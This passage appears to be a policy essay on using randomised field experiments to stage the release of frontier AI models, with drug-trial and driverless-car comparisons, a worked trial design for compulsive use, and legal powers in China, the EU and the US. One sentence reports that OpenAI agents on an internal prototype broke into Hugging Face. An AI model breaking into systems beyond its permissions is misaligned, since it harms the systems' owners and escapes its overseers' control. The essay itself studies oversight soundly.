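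Fear is harder to measure because frightened people may not admit to it. One method is a list experiment, in which half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I avoid criticising the city government online". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of people avoid such criticism, and no individual has had to say so. Governments can forbid such surveys. The best general remedy is to let independent researchers and the people affected choose some of the outcomes before the experiment begins, and to publish the list of outcomes.

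### Exposures that researchers should not test

Some exposures are too dangerous to test on anyone. No ethics committee should let researchers assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that has no safeguards. But a trial that finds no harm among healthy adults using a filtered chatbot is not evidence that an unfiltered one is safe for a teenager in crisis.

Asking for consent doesn't always protect the people at risk either. The Polish trial did not require patients' consent, partly because the AI was an approved and minimally invasive device. Yet if the doctors did lose skill, the patients most clearly harmed were those examined without AI, and a consent form about the device would have seemed irrelevant to them. Job seekers who lose out to people with AI may never learn that an experiment took place.

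Randomising whole towns makes this problem worse, since researchers can't ask every resident for consent and residents can't easily leave. Van de Poel proposed that a democratically legitimate body approve such experiments. This is reasonable for a modest risk, such as a new AI tutor in every school, but a council's vote would not justify exposing residents to a serious risk.

Simulation avoids putting anyone at risk. Researchers can have one language model play a person in crisis, let a chatbot reply, and count the dangerous answers. They can repeat this thousands of times, and again whenever the chatbot changes. The simulation shows what the chatbot would write, but not how the reply would affect a real person.

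Researchers can also simulate markets. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a shopping tool that showed the full price saved its users most of the cost of hidden charges. The paper simulates a market with language models to study who pays for such savings once sellers respond.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Hotels must earn an average of $100 a room to stay in business. They charge $90 plus a $20 fee that half of the guests fail to avoid. A small trial gives an AI assistant to a few of these guests, and each saves $20. Then half of the guests who used to pay the fee get the assistant, so only a quarter of all guests still pay it. To earn the same amount, hotels raise the basic price to $95:

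95 + (1/4 × 20) = $100

Guests with the assistant now save $15 each, while everyone else pays $5 more. The others outnumber them three to one, so the gains and losses cancel out, but the small trial would have shown only the gains.

Simulated sellers and customers may not behave like real ones. Researchers could check this by simulating a real experiment, such as the French one, and seeing whether job seekers who got no help lose about two percentage points. But the French results may be in the language model's training data, so a fair test would need an experiment whose results haven't been published yet.

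## Whether field experiments could support staged release of frontier systems

Simulations and laboratory tests don't put the public at risk, but eventually real people have to use a new system. Staged release makes it available to successively larger groups, with a decision at each step to continue, pause or withdraw. A field experiment could inform those decisions. If a company gives a new model to 10,000 people and asks another 10,000 to wait, researchers can compare the two groups before 100 million people have it.

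### Drug trials and driverless-car permits

Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it sends its laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. In phase 1, the company gives the drug to roughly 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, it treats up to several hundred patients to see whether the drug seems to work and what the common side effects are. In phase 3, usually a randomised trial, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in about 300 to 3,000 patients. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so about 6% get through all three. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, and monitoring continues afterwards.

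California uses a looser version of this system for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment to the public. Another agency decides whether a company may charge for rides. In August 2023 that agency let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. California could reverse a stage quickly, but its officials depended on the company for much of their information.

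Chinese cities have also removed human supervision step by step. In Beijing, companies moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. A national pilot limits where and how fast cars may drive themselves. In December 2025, it approved its first two models, one to drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain roads in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 in Beijing.

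None of these permits required proof that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, showed why in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it was no worse only after driving

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

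without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Regulators therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, and keep counting deaths as the fleet grows.

A chatbot is easier to test than a drug or a car in several ways. The company can randomly assign versions to users, often without telling them which one they have, record what they do, and switch a version off remotely. But a drug stays the same throughout its trials and mainly affects the patient who takes it, whereas developers keep changing their models, people find many uses for them, and the harm may fall on people who have never used them. Driverless cars also endanger bystanders, but a model that can break into computers will attract people who want to use it for that, and a trial of volunteers would miss them.

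### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for spam and fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. By then outside researchers had studied how convincing its text was and how well software could detect it, and other programmers had published a similar model. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this was weak evidence of safety because people can run a downloaded model without the developer knowing what they generate.

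The restricted releases of 2026 began in April with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Amazon's cloud business offered it only to approved organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software got access first, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Anthropic said the model had already identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

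On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 through internal evaluations, red-teaming and outside adversarial testing.

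Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the commerce secretary cited an official evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

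These models moved from one stage to the next on the basis of new safeguards, laboratory tests and official judgements about security. None of that evidence came from comparing people who had a model with people who did not. This was reasonable for hacking. Anthropic chose the first organisations because it trusted them, so their good behaviour could not show what strangers would do.

Early access could still have answered other questions. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters too cautious at first, so they also caught some legitimate scientific work. It expected to reduce these mistakes as testing continued after launch. It could have given a looser filter to half of its vetted users, chosen by lottery, and counted how many legitimate requests each filter blocked. Laboratory attacks would have shown whether the looser filter also let through a larger number of dangerous requests.

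### A randomised stage between testing and general release

A more complete scheme would still require systems to pass pre-deployment tests, and would then add a randomised trial before general release.

| Stage | Who has the new model | Length | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry tests | Company and government testers | As long as needed | Acceptable risk from weapons, hacking and loss of control |
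| Small trial | 500 consenting adults | 2 weeks | No serious fault, and a working way to switch the model off |
| Randomised trial | 10,000 of 20,000 consenting adults, by lottery | 12 weeks, plus 2 to decide | Named harms below a limit set in advance |
| Larger trial | 500,000 of a million consenting adults, by lottery | 12 weeks | Rarer harms below a limit set in advance |
| General release | All eligible users | Continuing | No serious new harm in monitoring |

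The researchers would invite a random sample of the company's users, since people who apply for early access are probably keener on AI than most. The control group would keep the current model and get the new one after the trial. Many of them would also use other companies' chatbots, but this is less of a problem than in a trial of AI's overall effect, because a regulator deciding on a release wants to know what the new model would add to the AI that people already use.

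Before the lottery, the researchers would publish which harms they would count, how they would count them and which results would stop the trial. They would also plan when to look at the data. Looking every week and stopping at the first alarming result would produce many false alarms, because random variation could look like harm in any given week. Sequential analysis avoids this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need, which keeps the trial's overall risk of a false alarm at the planned level.

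In medical trials, an independent data board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians, sees the results for each group while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue. In 2002 an American trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women stopped about three years early on its board's advice, after breast cancers passed a limit set in advance. A similar board for AI releases would need its own access to the company's records, rather than relying on the company's summary as California's officials had. It would also need people who understand social harms, not just software engineers.

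Records also have to last long enough. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A twelve-week trial would need participants' permission to keep some of that data longer, or a way to extract the necessary measures before it is deleted.

### Compulsive use over twelve weeks

Suppose the new model has a better memory and a more engaging voice than its predecessor, and officials worry about compulsive use. Every four weeks, participants answer questions about lost sleep, missed work and failed attempts to cut down on their use. A participant becomes a case the first time their score passes an agreed cut-off. With the old model, 4% of people, or 400 in 10,000, become cases within twelve weeks.

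The board looks at the results after four, eight and twelve weeks. For an uncommon harm and two equal groups, it can calculate

z ≈ (cases with new model − cases with old model) / √(total cases)

A single check of the data would normally use a z-score threshold of 1.96. Using that threshold at each of three checks would raise the chance that a model with no effect appears harmful from the intended 2.5% to about 5%. A threshold of 2.29 at every check brings the chance back to 2.5%.

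| Time | Cases with old model | Cases with new model that would trigger a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 133 | 174 or more |
| 8 weeks | 267 | 323 or more |
| 12 weeks | 400 | 468 or more |

If the new model raised the twelve-week rate from 4% to 6%, the board would have about a 92% chance of detecting the increase at the first look, after four weeks. By then the trial would have caused about 67 extra cases. Releasing the model to 100 million similar people would have caused about 670,000 extra cases in the same period.

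To justify wider access, the company should have to show that any harm is below a limit, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did for interval cancers, because failing to detect a harm isn't enough. Suppose the tolerated rise is one percentage point, from 4% to 5%, and the model passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below that limit. With 400 cases in the control group, it would pass with 444 cases or fewer. A result between 445 and 467 would be inconclusive, and the board could keep the release at its current size while researchers collected more data under a plan agreed beforehand.

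If nobody dropped out, a model with no effect on compulsive use would pass about 94% of the time, and one that raised the rate by the full tolerated percentage point would pass about 2.5% of the time. That rise would still mean a million more compulsive users in every 100 million. Whether the model's benefits justify that is not a statistical question, so an elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, should decide it. Halving the tolerated rise would require about four times as many participants.

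Passing would provide evidence about only one harm, in consenting adults, over twelve weeks. Children and people in a mental-health crisis would not have taken part, so the result would not show that the model is safe for them, and a sensible regulator would keep separate restrictions for these groups. The larger trial could detect a rise in crises from 1 to about 1.2 per 1,000 people if researchers could count crises accurately, but it would miss harms that build up over years.

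### Sixteen weeks compared with a 60-to-90-day wait

Researchers could recruit the 20,000 people while the entry tests were still running. Starting from the day the model passed those tests, the timetable would be:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Small trial begins |
| 15 | Randomised trial begins |
| 42 | First look at the results |
| 70 | Second look |
| 98 | Final look |
| 112 | Decision on the larger trial |
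| 196 | Larger trial ends |

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a shorter delay for a different purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay outlining possible legislation, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause on AI development as infeasible and undesirable but argues for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days and may lengthen that period.

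If a trial on the public had to fit into these waiting periods, the 14-day period would end before the randomised trial began. The 60-day period would allow only the first look at the results. The 90-day period would allow two looks, enough to detect a large rise in compulsive use but not to complete the test for wider access.

Amodei's 14-day wait would bar a developer from using a model for AI research but not from releasing it to the public, so it could run alongside a staged release. A model that had passed its entry tests could go to 10,000 members of the public during the wait. The wait would also be more useful if a result had to come in before it ended. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage that calls the 14 days "an experiment" but specifies only a duration, without an outcome or a comparison.

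### Legal powers over release

China has the most direct power to impose staged release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The national standard for these assessments relies on test questions. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Companies must block some political material, so a pass is partly evidence of successful censorship.

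In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI companions that came closer to staged release. They proposed a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. A regulator could ask for trial results at that point. Findings from China's social experiments could also shape these assessments, because the 2025 guidelines tell researchers to turn their findings into standards. If an experiment showed that a certain design made teenagers dependent on a companion, officials could add a test for that design. But neither the guidelines nor the 2023 rules make a release depend on an experiment's result.

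The European Union does not approve general-purpose models before release, though signatories to its code of practice must report on the riskiest ones beforehand. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it for refusing. It can also demand safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to society as a whole. A good field trial could help substantiate such a concern. The code accepts human uplift studies as one way to evaluate a model, but it does not require companies to run a trial among ordinary users.

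The United States has mostly relied on agreement with companies. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. None of them requires a field experiment. The auditor could check the data from one, but the accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal duties.

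The pre-release testing scheme under Trump's executive order of June 2026 is also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that developers may help choose the trusted partners who get early access. Such early access could be the first stage of a larger scheme, although it is aimed at cybersecurity rather than social effects. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomed the order but argued that voluntary frameworks are not enough.

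The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that the American government can stop a release. But a ban based on nationality is a clumsy way to stage a release, especially if a company can comply only by shutting out everyone. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts". Such a law could name the harms, the limits and the independent board in advance, so a company would know which result would stop its product.

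### Open weights, internal use and competition

Staged release works only while the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the weights. People could remove the safeguards and keep using the model even if it failed its trial. A regulator could require the company to run the trial on its own servers and publish the weights only if the model passed. This would help, but the trial would not cover the altered versions that people make afterwards, so publishing the weights should have to meet a stricter standard than general release through a website. One country's rules also could not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model. If one appeared six months later, the staged release would have given people six months to fix software and prepare institutions.

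The scheme also starts too late for harms that arise inside the company. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on an internal prototype. Companies therefore need separate limits on internal use, and Anthropic has moved in this direction by postponing the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Even a strict wait may not slow AI progress much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait before each new model's use in research would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

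Another drawback of keeping a model from the public while using it internally is that it widens the gap in power between the leading lab and everyone else, according to Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026). Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but suggested that a lab that does want to should stop using its best model for frontier research and let others use it. This is a good argument against an indefinite restricted stage, but not against twelve weeks of testing. Releasing a model to everyone after it had failed its tests for hacking or weapons would also be dangerous.

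Competition may be harder to deal with. Trump withdrew an earlier version of the executive order over fears that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The proposed trial would take 112 days even without the larger stage. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that the best systems can do would roughly double in that time, so a company that waited alone could be selling an outdated product.

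Even so, some companies have accepted delays. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and in that time found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. A restricted stage can also bring in revenue, because Anthropic charges vetted organisations for Mythos. But The Straits Times suggests that commercial pressure explains why its 14-day wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei recommends.

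A law could reduce this pressure by requiring every company that sells in a large market to follow the same stages. The EU could do this for its own users, and companies that want those customers would have a reason to cooperate. Such a law would not bind a company that stayed out of Europe or an army developing AI in secret. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring the full trial only for large changes in capability or design, and a shorter one for routine updates.

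Delay can also hurt people who would benefit from the model. If the model can find security holes, a hospital without access stays vulnerable for longer. If it gives better medical advice, the control group gets worse advice for twelve weeks. This objection is strongest when a model is clearly better and its risks are small, and then the regulator should shorten the trial or skip it. It is weaker when nobody knows whether the benefits exceed the harms, because the control group may end up better off. The board could also end the wait early if the new model proved much safer or more useful than the old one, although this would leave less time to detect harms that develop slowly.

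When access to a model is limited, there is a good opportunity to allocate some places by lottery. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its Mythos programme, it could have sent the model immediately to the most critical ones, then drawn the remaining places at random from equally qualified applicants. Researchers could have compared how quickly applicants who won places in the draw and those who did not fixed serious vulnerabilities. That would have measured how much access to the model helped, which a regulator needs to know before deciding how long other people should wait for it.
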